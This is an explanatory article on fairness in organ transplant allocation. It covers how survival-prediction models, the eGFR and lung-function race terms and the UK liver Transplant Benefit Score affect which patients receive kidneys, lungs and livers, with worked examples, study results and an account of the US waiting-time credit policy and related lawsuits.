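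Most deceased donors give two kidneys, which go to two people. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had to choose between the two recipients would have picked the one whose graft lasted longer.

The data cover 111,518 US transplants between 2000 and 2016, from 55,759 donors. The models used facts available before surgery, including the age, body mass index, sex and race of donor and recipient and the number of HLA mismatches. Matsuura and colleagues could judge a model's choice only if one graft had failed while the other was still working. That left 11,952 usable pairs, about a fifth of all pairs.

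They trained five models: a form of Cox regression (Coxnet), three neural networks (DeepSurv, DeepHit and N-MTLR) and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. They also tried three rules that each use a single fact. The table gives the median estimate of extra graft-years per transplant compared with a random pick.

| Model or rule | Right picks | Graft-years gained | Black recipients picked | Hispanic | White | Asian |
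|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxnet | 59.8% | 2.06 | 30% | 56% | 65% | 68% |
| DeepHit | 59.9% | 2.03 | 32% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| DeepSurv | 59.9% | 2.10 | 30% | 57% | 64% | 75% |
| N-MTLR | 59.4% | 1.94 | 30% | 56% | 64% | 71% |
| Random forest | 60.1% | 2.06 | 31% | 57% | 64% | 63% |
| Older recipient | 57.0% | 1.62 | | | | |
| Race alone | 55.3% | 1.09 | | | | |
| Fewer HLA mismatches | 52.6% | 0.48 | | | | |

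The race rule picked Asian recipients first, then Hispanic, White and Black recipients, in order of average graft survival. It was right only five percentage points more often than chance, so race is a poor guide for choosing between any two patients. The age rule, which picks the older recipient, achieved nearly four-fifths of the best models' gain over chance.

### What two graft-years are worth

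The models predicted how long the kidney would last. If a recipient died with a working kidney, Matsuura and colleagues treated the graft as one that had not yet failed. They attribute the success of the age rule to older people's immune systems, which tolerate a foreign kidney better. But the measure includes years that a graft would have worked after the patient's death. Suppose a graft would work for 14 years in a 70-year-old who has 8 years to live, and for 11 years in a 40-year-old. A perfect model of this kind would pick the 70-year-old, who would die six years before the graft was due to fail. The 2008 plan, which counted years of life gained over dialysis, would have shifted kidneys towards younger patients.

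Matsuura and colleagues calculate that a gain of 1.5 to 2.5 years on each of about 21,000 transplants a year would come to 31,500 to 52,500 graft-years. They warn that the real improvement would probably be smaller, because the comparison is with a random pick and not with current policy. The estimate may also be too high because it comes from the fifth of pairs in which at least one graft had already failed, and the two recipients' results may differ less in the rest. Also, a patient who isn't picked may take a later kidney, which would cancel part of the gain.

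### Who the models pick

Black patients made up 39% of the people in the usable pairs but only about 23% of those the models selected. The five models hardly differed on this. Their results varied more for Asian recipients, though only 1,221 were in these pairs.

Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in outcomes. *Ethnicity matching and outcomes after kidney transplantation in the United Kingdom* reports that Black recipients of kidneys from deceased donors lost their grafts at 1.34 times the rate of White recipients (95% interval 1.04 to 1.74), after adjustment for donor, recipient and graft characteristics. The way Matsuura and colleagues chose pairs also matters. A pair is usable only if a graft failed. Black recipients' grafts fail sooner, so Black patients are over-represented (39% against 33% in the full data), and those included probably had worse prospects than Black recipients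 in general. Counting which patients a model picks doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the researchers could have reported selection rates for all 55,759 pairs.

The study measures fairness only by demographic parity, which here means that each group's members are picked half the time. This measure can't separate a real difference in outcomes from an error in the model, but the race rule's result allows a rough estimate of each. Between two recipients of the same race, that rule does no better than chance, so its whole advantage over chance, about 630 pairs, came from mixed pairs. Even if every one of those involved a Black recipient whose graft failed first, Black recipients still had the longer-lasting graft about 43% of the time. The models picked them about 30% of the time. On this estimate, a model that predicted perfectly would have left Black recipients about 7 points short of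 parity, compared with 20 for the real models. Most of the gap then comes from weak prediction, which can bunch a group's members together in the ranking even when their outcomes are spread out.

Equalised odds would measure this directly, by comparing how often the models picked the people in each group whose grafts actually lasted longer. Matsuura and colleagues don't report it. Suppose the models were right for 60% of both Black recipients and everyone else. The published selection rates and the 43% estimate then imply the following.

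| Out of every 1,000 recipients | Black | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Graft outlasted the partner's | 430 | 543 |
| Picked by the model | 300 | 625 |
| Picked, and graft outlasted the partner's | 165 | 384 |
| Share of longer-lasting grafts picked | 38% | 71% |

Black recipients whose grafts would have lasted longer were about half as likely to be picked as others in the same position, though the models were equally accurate for both groups. The true figures could differ, but anyone with the data could calculate them.

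A calibration test would show whether the models are also wrong about Black recipients as a group. If these recipients' grafts last longer than predicted, correcting the models would save graft-years and narrow the gap. Matsuura and colleagues leave calibration to future work.

### Equal accuracy, unequal allocation

Many studies check fairness by comparing a model's C-index across groups, which can miss errors in how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other. Suppose grafts would last 10, 8 and 6 years in three patients from group A, and 9, 7 and 5 years in three from group B. A model orders the patients correctly within each group but ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. Its C-index is a perfect 1 in both groups. If there are three kidneys, all three go to A, although the three longest-lasting grafts would be two in A and one in B.

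Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose a measure that catches this. They split the C-index by the groups of the two people compared:

*xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)*

Here *R* is the predicted risk and *T* is the time until the graft fails. The measure is the chance that the model gives the higher risk to the person whose graft fails first, when that person is in group *a* and the other is in group *b*. In the example, the model correctly ranks all six pairs in which B's graft fails first and incorrectly ranks all three in which A's does. The ordinary C-index, which averages these results with those from pairs within each group, is 0.8. Wang and colleagues proved that the C-index is always a weighted average of this kind, and their measure detected biases in models of heart disease that existing measures had missed.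 The measure would suit the kidney pairs well, since many of them are two people of different races with the same donor.

A 2025 contest to predict survival after stem-cell transplants used the narrower check. According to Ecosyste.ms, each entry's score was the average C-index across racial groups minus the standard deviation across those groups, so the model in the example above would earn a perfect score.

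Heart transplant models have a different weakness. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) converts complex models into simple point charts. Every model it tested was worse at distinguishing good prospects from bad among Black recipients than among White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069 on a scale like the C-index. The gap for Hispanic recipients was 0.005 to 0.053. The charts' calibration did not differ between groups. As with the depression model that Petersen and colleagues trained, people with good prospects in the groups the models predict less well could lose out.

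### Building fairness into the training

Another approach is to change how the model learns. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairly Predicting Graft Failure in Liver Transplant for Organ Assigning*, trained a neural network on 160,360 US liver transplants, with a penalty that grew as the average prediction for the largest group moved away from the average for everyone. Their parity gap is the largest difference between any two racial groups in the share of patients predicted to have graft failure. It was 60 percentage points for their model and 64 for an ordinary model built from decision trees. Their model was slightly less accurate (0.792 against 0.809).

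Recorded failure rates ranged only from about 25% to 36% across groups defined by race and sex, so neither figure can reflect a real difference in outcomes. Ding and colleagues used seven racial categories, the smallest with 400 people on the waiting list, and one group with an erratic rate can substantially change the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

Li, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *FERI*, used the same register with four racial groups. They noticed that a model often learns faster about one group than another. Their method treats prediction for each group as a separate task within one network and, after each round of training, gives less weight to the group whose predictions have just improved most. The network was about as accurate with this method as without it.

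| Gap between groups (percentage points) | Parity, before | Parity, with FERI | Equalised odds, before | Equalised odds, with FERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.46 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Adults and children | 7.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Racial groups | 11.6 | 10.3 | 19.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues highlight a 72% cut in the parity gap between men and women, but that gap was already under half a point. The gap between racial groups, by far the largest, shrank by about a tenth, and it's unclear that it should have shrunk. Grafts failed in 44.8% of Black recipients and 33.0% of Asian recipients, so a model that predicted every failure perfectly would have a parity gap of 11.8 points. The unadjusted model already had a gap of that size. The reduction in the equalised odds gap is better evidence of progress, because a perfect model would have no such gap.

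Comparing failure rates between groups also requires care, because the records run from 1987 to 2018 and the models predict only whether a graft failed. A group with more recent transplants looks healthier because its grafts have had less time to fail.

Some researchers blame unequal accuracy on the size of the groups. *A Multi-Step Precision Pathway for Predicting Allograft Survival in Heterogeneous Cohorts* argues that a single model fits the majority best, and proposes a model that treats different kinds of kidney recipients differently. Van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation*, tested the simplest remedy by cutting the number of White and Black kidney recipients in their training data to match the number of Hispanic recipients. The errors for each group barely changed. The cause may instead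 be missing information about the patients, which reweighting the records cannot supply.

### Taking race out

Matsuura and colleagues included race as an input and did not report results without it, so their study can't show whether removing it would close the gap. Removing it may do little if other inputs carry the same information. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* warns that models can reproduce past inequities even when race is not an input.

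In the closest test for kidneys, van de Klundert and colleagues trained three models on US transplants from 2011 to 2013, using the variables that make up the official donor and recipient scores. The recipient score doesn't include race. All three models overestimated five-year graft survival for Black recipients by about 7 percentage points and underestimated it for Asian recipients by about 6. The researchers then simulated 30 years of allocation in which each kidney went to the compatible patient with the longest predicted graft survival.

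| Chance of a transplant | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 69% | 62% | 63% | 56% |
| Random forest | 59% | 56% | 70% | 59% |
| Longest wait first | 59% | 63% | 62% | 59% |

Two models without recipient race, trained on the same records and equally accurate overall, favoured different groups. The Cox model favoured Black patients because it overestimated their graft survival. Leaving race out of the 2008 score probably protected them in much the same way. The random forest favoured White patients, apparently because it linked long survival to characteristics more common among them. A third model, a single decision tree, used so few facts about patients that most patients tied, and the kidneys went to whoever had waited longest. Van de Klundert and colleagues didn't run the same models with race included, so they couldn't measure the effect of leaving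 it out.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* makes that comparison for cancer, testing four ways of handling race in a model that guides check-ups after surgery. Without race, the model was less well calibrated for minority patients than for White patients and missed more of their recurrences. Including race reduced both problems. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), two US medical societies have kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it would have reduced accuracy most for underserved groups.

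The lesson doesn't apply simply to organs. Cancer patients with a higher predicted risk get more check-ups, but kidney patients with a higher predicted risk of graft failure move down the ranking. If a group's grafts do fail sooner, adding race may make the model more accurate but reduce the group's access to transplants. There is little evidence either way. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that few studies have measured how removing race affects the disparities that worry its critics.

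Donor race is a simpler case because it changes a kidney's rating, not a patient's. Miller, Lyden and colleagues found in *Impacts of removing race from the calculation of the kidney donor profile* that dropping race from the US donor index hardly affected its predictions.

Officials could also leave the prediction unchanged and address fairness in the allocation rule. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* argues for separating prediction from allocation, since a good prediction of survival doesn't by itself justify a place in the queue. Van de Klundert and colleagues simulated one such rule, which added credit for waiting time to the Cox model's predictions. Average predicted graft survival was 2,677 days using the model alone, 2,579 when the longest-waiting patient always came first, and 2,648 under the combined rule. The combined rule kept about 70% of the model's gain over waiting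 time alone and narrowed the difference between Black and Asian patients' chances of a transplant from 12.5 percentage points to 9.5, but it did not correct the model's errors about either group.

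## Race as an input to kidney and lung formulas

Long before anyone trained a survival model on transplant records, doctors had to decide whether to include race in the formulas that estimate kidney and lung function. Transplant systems use the results when they list and rank patients, so a race term in either formula can delay when a patient joins a waiting list or change their priority.

### The kidney multiplier

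The kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is slow, so doctors usually estimate it from a blood test. This estimate, the eGFR, is given in millilitres per minute. It is around 100 in healthy young adults and often below 15 in people close to needing dialysis.

In 1999, researchers adjusted the equation then in use so that Black patients got a higher result than other people with the same blood test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). That equation multiplied a Black patient's result by about 1.21. A successor published in 2009, called CKD-EPI, used 1.159. For a patient with failing kidneys, the 2009 equation is

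*eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ k)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)*

Here creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and *k* is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else (HCPLive, *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, 2026).

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.69, the equation gives an eGFR of 18.0, or 20.9 if his record says that he is Black. US rules let an adult on the kidney list start building up waiting time once the eGFR is 20 or below, or once dialysis begins. If the man is White, he can start now, but if he is Black, he has to wait until his eGFR without the multiplier falls to about 17.3 or he needs dialysis. Waiting time largely determines an adult's rank for most kidneys, so the delay lowers his priority.

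### For and against the term

The multiplier was based on the studies that produced the equations, in which Black participants had, on average, a higher measured filtration rate than other participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. Without the multiplier, the equations would have underestimated their kidney function on average. Underestimates can also harm patients, because a doctor may withhold a useful drug or prescribe too little of it.

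Critics replied that the early studies included few Black patients. The usual explanation for the difference, that Black people have more muscle, has not held up. Race is also a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference, because the form offered two options, "Black" and "Not Black", with no place for someone of mixed ancestry. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that the common estimates matched their directly measured function poorly. Without the multiplier, the patients' eGFR fell below 20 sooner. Consumer Reports describes a study of more than 56,000 Boston-area patients in which removing the multiplier would have moved a third of the Black patients into a more severe class of kidney disease, and some of them would have been referred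 for a transplant earlier.

In 2021 a new CKD-EPI equation dropped race. Its developers refitted the other terms instead of deleting the race multiplier, and tested the result on 4,050 people whose filtration rate other researchers had measured directly. The table gives the median error, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else |
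|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function because its race multiplier was too large. Removing the multiplier underestimates their kidney function by an even larger amount, and the 2021 equation makes errors of similar size in opposite directions for the two groups. None of the three is calibrated in both groups. The 50-year-old man now gets an estimate of 19.1 whatever his race, so a Black man qualifies earlier than before, while a White man's estimate is a point higher, which hurts his chances.

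Removing race made the new equation less accurate, on average, for White and Asian patients. But the errors are smaller in absolute terms near the threshold of 20, and every version of the equation is off by more than 30% for over a tenth of people, which means an error of more than 6 points at a true rate of 20. A patient close to the threshold is better served by a direct measurement, which the transplant rules also accept. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

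Hospitals have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, according to McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*. Transplant programmes had less choice.

### Giving back the lost time

From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network prohibited race-based eGFR values in transplantation. The ban did not help people already waiting with a late start date, so in December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to backdate their waiting time, as UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains. The order took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave every kidney programme a year to review its whole list. A Black candidate qualifies with a past eGFR result that was above 20 with the multiplier and would have been 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

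The work was heavy, and transplant staff who commented on the draft had warned that the number of patients to review would make it difficult (HRSA, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, 2022). Programmes still have to check new candidates, and in 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed monitoring whether they do (Poff, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

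Dexter Welch had one of the longer delays. The court opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw) records a September 2011 test that put his eGFR at 23 with the older multiplier and 19 without it. He began dialysis in April 2018, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center registered him in 2019, counting his waiting time from the start of dialysis. In late 2023 Vanderbilt found the 2011 result, and he received 2,417 days of credit, worth 6.62 points. By then he had been inactive on the list for more than a year because of his health, and inactive patients can't receive a kidney.

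### What the credits did

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the policy in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. It covered 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) gives the results:

| | |
|---|---|
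| Candidates credited, January 2023 to June 2025 | 21,119 |
| Median credit | 1.7 years |
| Total time restored | 51,061 years |
| Change in transplant rate, Black candidates | +5.3 per 1,000 listings |
| Change in transplant rate, all others | +0.6 per 1,000 listings (not significant) |

The average credit was 2.4 years, well above the median, so a minority of patients had lost far more time than the rest. After the initial jump, transplant rates declined gradually at the same pace in both groups, which suggests that the gain for Black candidates lasted to the end of the study. By then, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney, but White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

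An earlier analysis supports the same conclusion. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared Black candidates with others who had similar characteristics and had waited as long. The transplant rate rose only for the Black candidates. Deaths on the waiting list were falling in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

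Neither study measured life-years. The credits changed which patients received kidneys, and whether this increased or reduced total years of life depends on who would otherwise have received those kidneys.

Most Black candidates got no credit. In Khazanchi's study, 27% did, according to Oza (2026), *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado put the share at 32% of Black listings in the first year (Glasgow (2026), *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients*). Some of those without credit had lost no time, while others had lost time but couldn't prove it, because the credit depends on an old blood test. At one centre, 274 patients were eligible and 109 received credit, while 104 had no suitable laboratory record, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

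The remedy works best for people who saw a doctor regularly years ago. Someone who learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis has no earlier test to show. Khazanchi has said that the policy may make this inequality a little worse while narrowing the gap between Black and White patients. Schold also found large differences between transplant centres, perhaps because some were better at finding old records.

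### Objections to the credits

The most obvious objection is that crediting one patient moves another down the list. Doctors writing in the journal alongside Khazanchi's study said it had debunked this worry, which goes too far. If every extra transplant for a Black candidate had replaced one for someone else, the loss would have been spread over more than twice as many people, lowering the rate for other candidates by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The study instead estimated a small rise. But the number of donated kidneys was growing in those years, as Khazanchi himself cautioned, so other candidates may have gained less than they would have without the credits. A kidney given to one patient still can't go to another, so the case for the policy has to be that the people who moved down had been ahead because of an error.

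Even then, the credit may be too generous, because it can cover time before the patient joined the list, as Welch's did. A White patient with an eGFR of 19 in 2011 who joined in 2019 would have had no credit for the years before dialysis, because the ordinary rules count those years only from registration. The policy in effect assumes that Black patients would have joined the list as soon as they qualified, which few people of any race do. But a doctor who saw an eGFR of 23 on the report had no reason to refer Welch in 2011, and nobody can now determine when each patient would have been listed.

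Hospitals may also use any formula without a race term, including the old one with the multiplier removed. That version underestimates Black patients' kidney function the most, so some patients probably receive credit for time when their true filtration rate was still above 20.

The credits also go only to Black candidates, and American courts are suspicious of government rules that name a race. The policy is easier to defend than a general preference, because each candidate must show that the multiplier changed a particular result. No passed-over candidate appears to have sued over the policy.

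### Lawsuits and federal policy

Black patients have filed lawsuits saying the correction came too late. By October 2024, at least ten people or groups had sued UNOS (Robinson, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, 2024). One of them, Anthony Randall, brought a proposed class action in California that also names the hospital Cedars-Sinai. He argues that evidence against the multiplier had emerged by 2011 but UNOS did not act until 2022 (Midpage, *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, 2024). UNOS responded to one such suit by saying its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

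The lawsuits have had mixed results. Most of the plaintiffs rely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. In Welch's case, UNOS argued that it was a contractor and received no such assistance. The judge ruled for UNOS on the Title VI claim before trial but let Welch's Title VI claim against Vanderbilt proceed. In February 2026, a judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's Title VI suit against UNOS (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026). The same month, a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether thousands of Black patients could sue UNOS and Cedars-Sinai as a class (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

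Political opposition has focused on a related policy. Medicare, the federal insurer, has a programme that pays hospitals for doing more kidney transplants, and the Biden administration invited those hospitals to submit plans for reducing racial and other gaps. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, petitioned for repeal, arguing that patients in urgent need would lose kidneys to people of another race who could wait. The hospitals' plans did not change the national ranking. The Trump administration removed the plans in a rule published on 1 June 2026, which states that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race", as quoted in The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026). The Federalist describes the earlier policy as a requirement to consider race, but the plans were voluntary, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant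 Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026).

A broader change followed in the autumn, when the federal health department stopped using disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effect on racial groups, as a test of discrimination under Title VI (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)). It will now be harder to challenge a formula that leaves race out but still gives one group far fewer organs, though a formula that names race, as the eGFR multiplier did, can still be challenged for treating people differently on purpose.

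### Kidneys from Black donors

The network also used race to rate the organs. Its Kidney Donor Profile Index ranks deceased donors' kidneys by the predicted risk that the graft will fail. Until October 2024, the formula raised the predicted risk by about 20% if the donor was Black. A worse rating can take a kidney out of the best fifth, which the 2014 rules prioritize for patients with long expected survival. It also makes surgeons more likely to turn the kidney down.

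The case for including race again relied on an average, because grafts from Black donors had failed sooner in the records. Part of the reason is a pair of variants in the APOL1 gene. Most Black donors do not have the risky combination, so the formula underrated many good kidneys to allow for a minority of riskier ones. Miller and colleagues found that dropping race hardly changed the index's predictions, so accuracy was also a weak reason to keep it.

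This race term mostly harmed people other than the donors it described. Black donors' families had their gift undervalued, and patients of every race lost kidneys that surgeons might have accepted with a better score. Cynthia Delgado, who served on a network task force, says in the National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* that some kidneys that once looked unsuitable will now be rated fit for transplant. But the new index does not show when a kidney carries the gene variants, and the recipient of such a kidney is somewhat more likely to be Black, because centres accept offers more often when donor and candidate are of the same race. Testing donors for the variants would serve patients better than either version of the index.

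The effect will be hard to measure because the network removed a penalty for hepatitis C from the index at the same time, as *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026) notes.

### Lung function

A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out. Doctors divide the result by the volume they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height to get the "percent predicted". They have long used a lower expected volume for Black people. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, the first person to report results by race was Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor who claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. Later studies with better motives also found lower average volumes among Black Americans. Medical societies began to recommend race-specific expected values in 2005, and an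 international set followed in 2012.

Suppose a race-specific table predicts that a healthy White man of a certain age and height can blow out 4.0 litres of air, and a healthy Black man of the same age and height 3.4 litres. (The volumes are invented.) If two such men have the same lung disease and each blows out 1.5 litres, the White patient scores 38% of his expected volume and the Black patient 44%, so the Black patient looks less ill. Durham (2025) reports that this can make it harder to join a lung transplant list. Lung function also affects a patient's priority once on the list.

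In 2022 the international group replaced the separate tables with a single average in which each of its four racial categories counts equally. The American Thoracic Society now recommends this average for everyone. In the example, the expected volume becomes about 3.8 litres and both patients score 40%. The Black patient looks sicker than before and the White patient slightly healthier, so the Black patient gains priority relative to the White patient where lung function counts towards urgency.

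Whether the average is right depends on why lung volumes differ. If polluted air, hard jobs and poverty caused the whole gap, the White value would be the healthy one for both men, and if they caused none of it, the separate tables would be correct. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* calculates that using the new average is equivalent to assuming that such harmful conditions caused 62% of the gap between Black and White Americans. A direct estimate put their share at 26%. The 62% results from counting four categories equally, not from a judgement about causes.

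The new scores predict deaths slightly better than the old ones, as supporters of the change point out, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a bad formula can predict deaths even better. The same analysis included a formula that assigns everyone the same expected volume, whatever their age, sex or height. For deaths within ten years, it scored 0.79 on a scale like the C-index, against 0.64 for the new average and 0.60 for the race-specific tables. Raw lung volume and people's chances of surviving both fall with age, which is enough to make such a formula predict deaths well.

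The better argument for removing race from lung formulas is that race-specific scores are miscalibrated. Several studies have found that Black and White people with the same raw lung volume have about the same risk of death, but a race-specific formula gives them different scores.

### What the number decides

Employers use the same test for a different purpose, to screen job applicants. In 1978 the US safety regulator required a race adjustment in cotton mills so that Black applicants would not lose jobs for having lung volumes that were normal in healthy Black workers. Without the adjustment, more Black applicants fail breathing tests for firefighting or commercial driving. The race-specific score gives the groups similar distributions, which is close to demographic parity, while the race-free score is better calibrated to the risk of death, and no score can do both because average lung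 volumes differ between the groups.

Removing race makes a Black patient's kidneys or lungs look worse on paper. Whether that helps depends on what someone does with the result.

| Use of the result | What a worse reading does | Effect on Black patients of removing race |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR for the kidney waiting list | Starts waiting time sooner | Helps |
| eGFR for prescribing | Lowers a dose or rules out a drug | Helps if the old reading was too high, harms if it was right |
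| Lung function for a lung transplant | Shows more urgent need | Helps |
| Lung function for disability payments | Can raise the payment | Helps |
| Lung function for cancer surgery | Can rule out the operation | Can harm |
| Lung function for firefighting | Can disqualify the applicant | Can harm |

A hospital could therefore use a race-free lung value to rank transplant candidates and still have reason to worry about using it to refuse cancer surgery. The table also gives some reason to check each use of a formula separately before changing it, which medical societies have rarely done.

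KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Besides the kidney and lung equations, American medical societies have revised their calculators for heart disease and for vaginal birth after a caesarean. Dozens of other tools still use race.

Patients are less sure than doctors that race should be removed from the formulas. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 40% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28% the race-averaged one. Among 66 American lung specialists, 9% preferred the race-specific equations and 64% the race-averaged one. The public was also less comfortable with a medical calculator using postcode, the usual substitute for race (47%), than with one using race or ethnicity (75%).

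## Liver scores that disadvantaged younger patients and women

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) has ranked most adults waiting for a liver since March 2018. It estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without one, but it counts only the first five years, and a young patient's gain mostly comes later. The score's problems came mainly from this choice of target, whereas those of the kidney and lung formulas came from one of their inputs.

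### How the UK score works

Before 2018, a donated liver went first to the transplant centre whose zone the donor had died in, and the doctors there usually gave it to their sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how a working group began looking for a national scheme in 2013. The group wanted to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later it recommended ranking patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant.

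Each time a liver becomes available, the software calculates a new TBS for every eligible patient. The score is the number of days the patient is expected to survive over the next five years with this liver, minus the number expected without a transplant. A separate model predicts each number. Five years is 1,826 days, so no score can exceed 1,826.

The current version uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. Every patient's score depends on age, type of liver disease, year of listing, five blood tests, kidney support, hospital admission, earlier abdominal surgery and fluid in the abdomen. For patients with liver cancer, it also depends on four more facts, including the number and size of their tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the original version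 used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. Its designers fitted the models to records of patients listed or transplanted between 2006 and 2012.

Some patients are offered livers before the ranking is used, including people whose livers have suddenly failed and children with a rare liver cancer. If a liver is good enough to split, children are offered the smaller part first. For nine in ten of the remaining livers, the software ranks adults within 20 kg of the donor's weight by TBS. It offers the other one in ten, chosen at random, to patients with "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant but do not fit the survival models. It ranks these patients by waiting time.

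The scheme covers only donors who died from loss of brain function. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a local centre, which chooses the patient, and are about twice as likely to fail. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors, and about 2,400 of the livers were allocated by TBS ranking, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

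### A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old

Two invented patients show what the five-year limit does. Farah is 30. Without a transplant, her chance of being alive falls in a straight line to 40% at five years, and with one it falls to 84%. George is 65. Without a transplant, his chance of being alive falls in a straight line to zero at two years, and with one it is 76% at five years.

| | Farah, 30 | George, 65 |
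|---|---|---|
| Years expected in the next five, no transplant | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Years expected in the next five, with transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Gain within five years | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| TBS, in days | about 400 | about 1,240 |
| Years expected over a lifetime, no transplant | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Years expected over a lifetime, with transplant | 29.8 | 12.0 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 24.3 | 11.0 |

The lifetime figures assume that the chances of survival keep falling in a straight line after year five. They reach zero at age 95 for Farah with a transplant, 45 for Farah without one, and 90 for George with one. George's score is three times Farah's, but she would gain more than twice as many years from a transplant.

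George would still rank ahead of Farah if the score counted survival over ten years, because he would gain 6.7 years and she would gain 3.6. She would overtake him only if it counted survival over about 21 years. Designers who wanted the score to reflect lifetime gains would therefore need outcomes from patients who had surgery two decades ago.

Treating George first could also save more years of life, because Farah can wait for another liver and he can't. If she gets an equally good liver later, her 24.3 years aren't lost. Assuming that George gets no second offer and that waiting doesn't harm Farah, choosing him saves more years if her chance of a later transplant is above 55%. Of the patients who joined the UK list in 2022/23, 68% had a transplant within two years.

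The argument's weak point is that Farah's chance of a later liver depends on the score. If she ranks below people like George every time, she may wait until she is very ill. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients visibly deteriorate on the list, which jeopardises the eventual operation, and that some die waiting for a liver.

### Evidence in favour

Before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant tested four rules on the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and the 629 livers that became available. It counted the patients who died or became too ill for surgery and added up every patient's expected survival, whether or not they got a liver.

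| Rule | Died or removed as too ill | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit did best, but ranking by need prevented just as many deaths and achieved 89% of the extra years. The benefit score, which required a second model and donor data, added 75 patient-years over need, or 1.4%. The simulation used the same kind of survival models that it was testing, so it could not show whether their predictions were wrong.

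*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen and colleagues, 2024) compared registry data from before and after the scheme's launch. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer after being listed. Survival after surgery did not get worse, although treating sicker patients might be expected to lower it.

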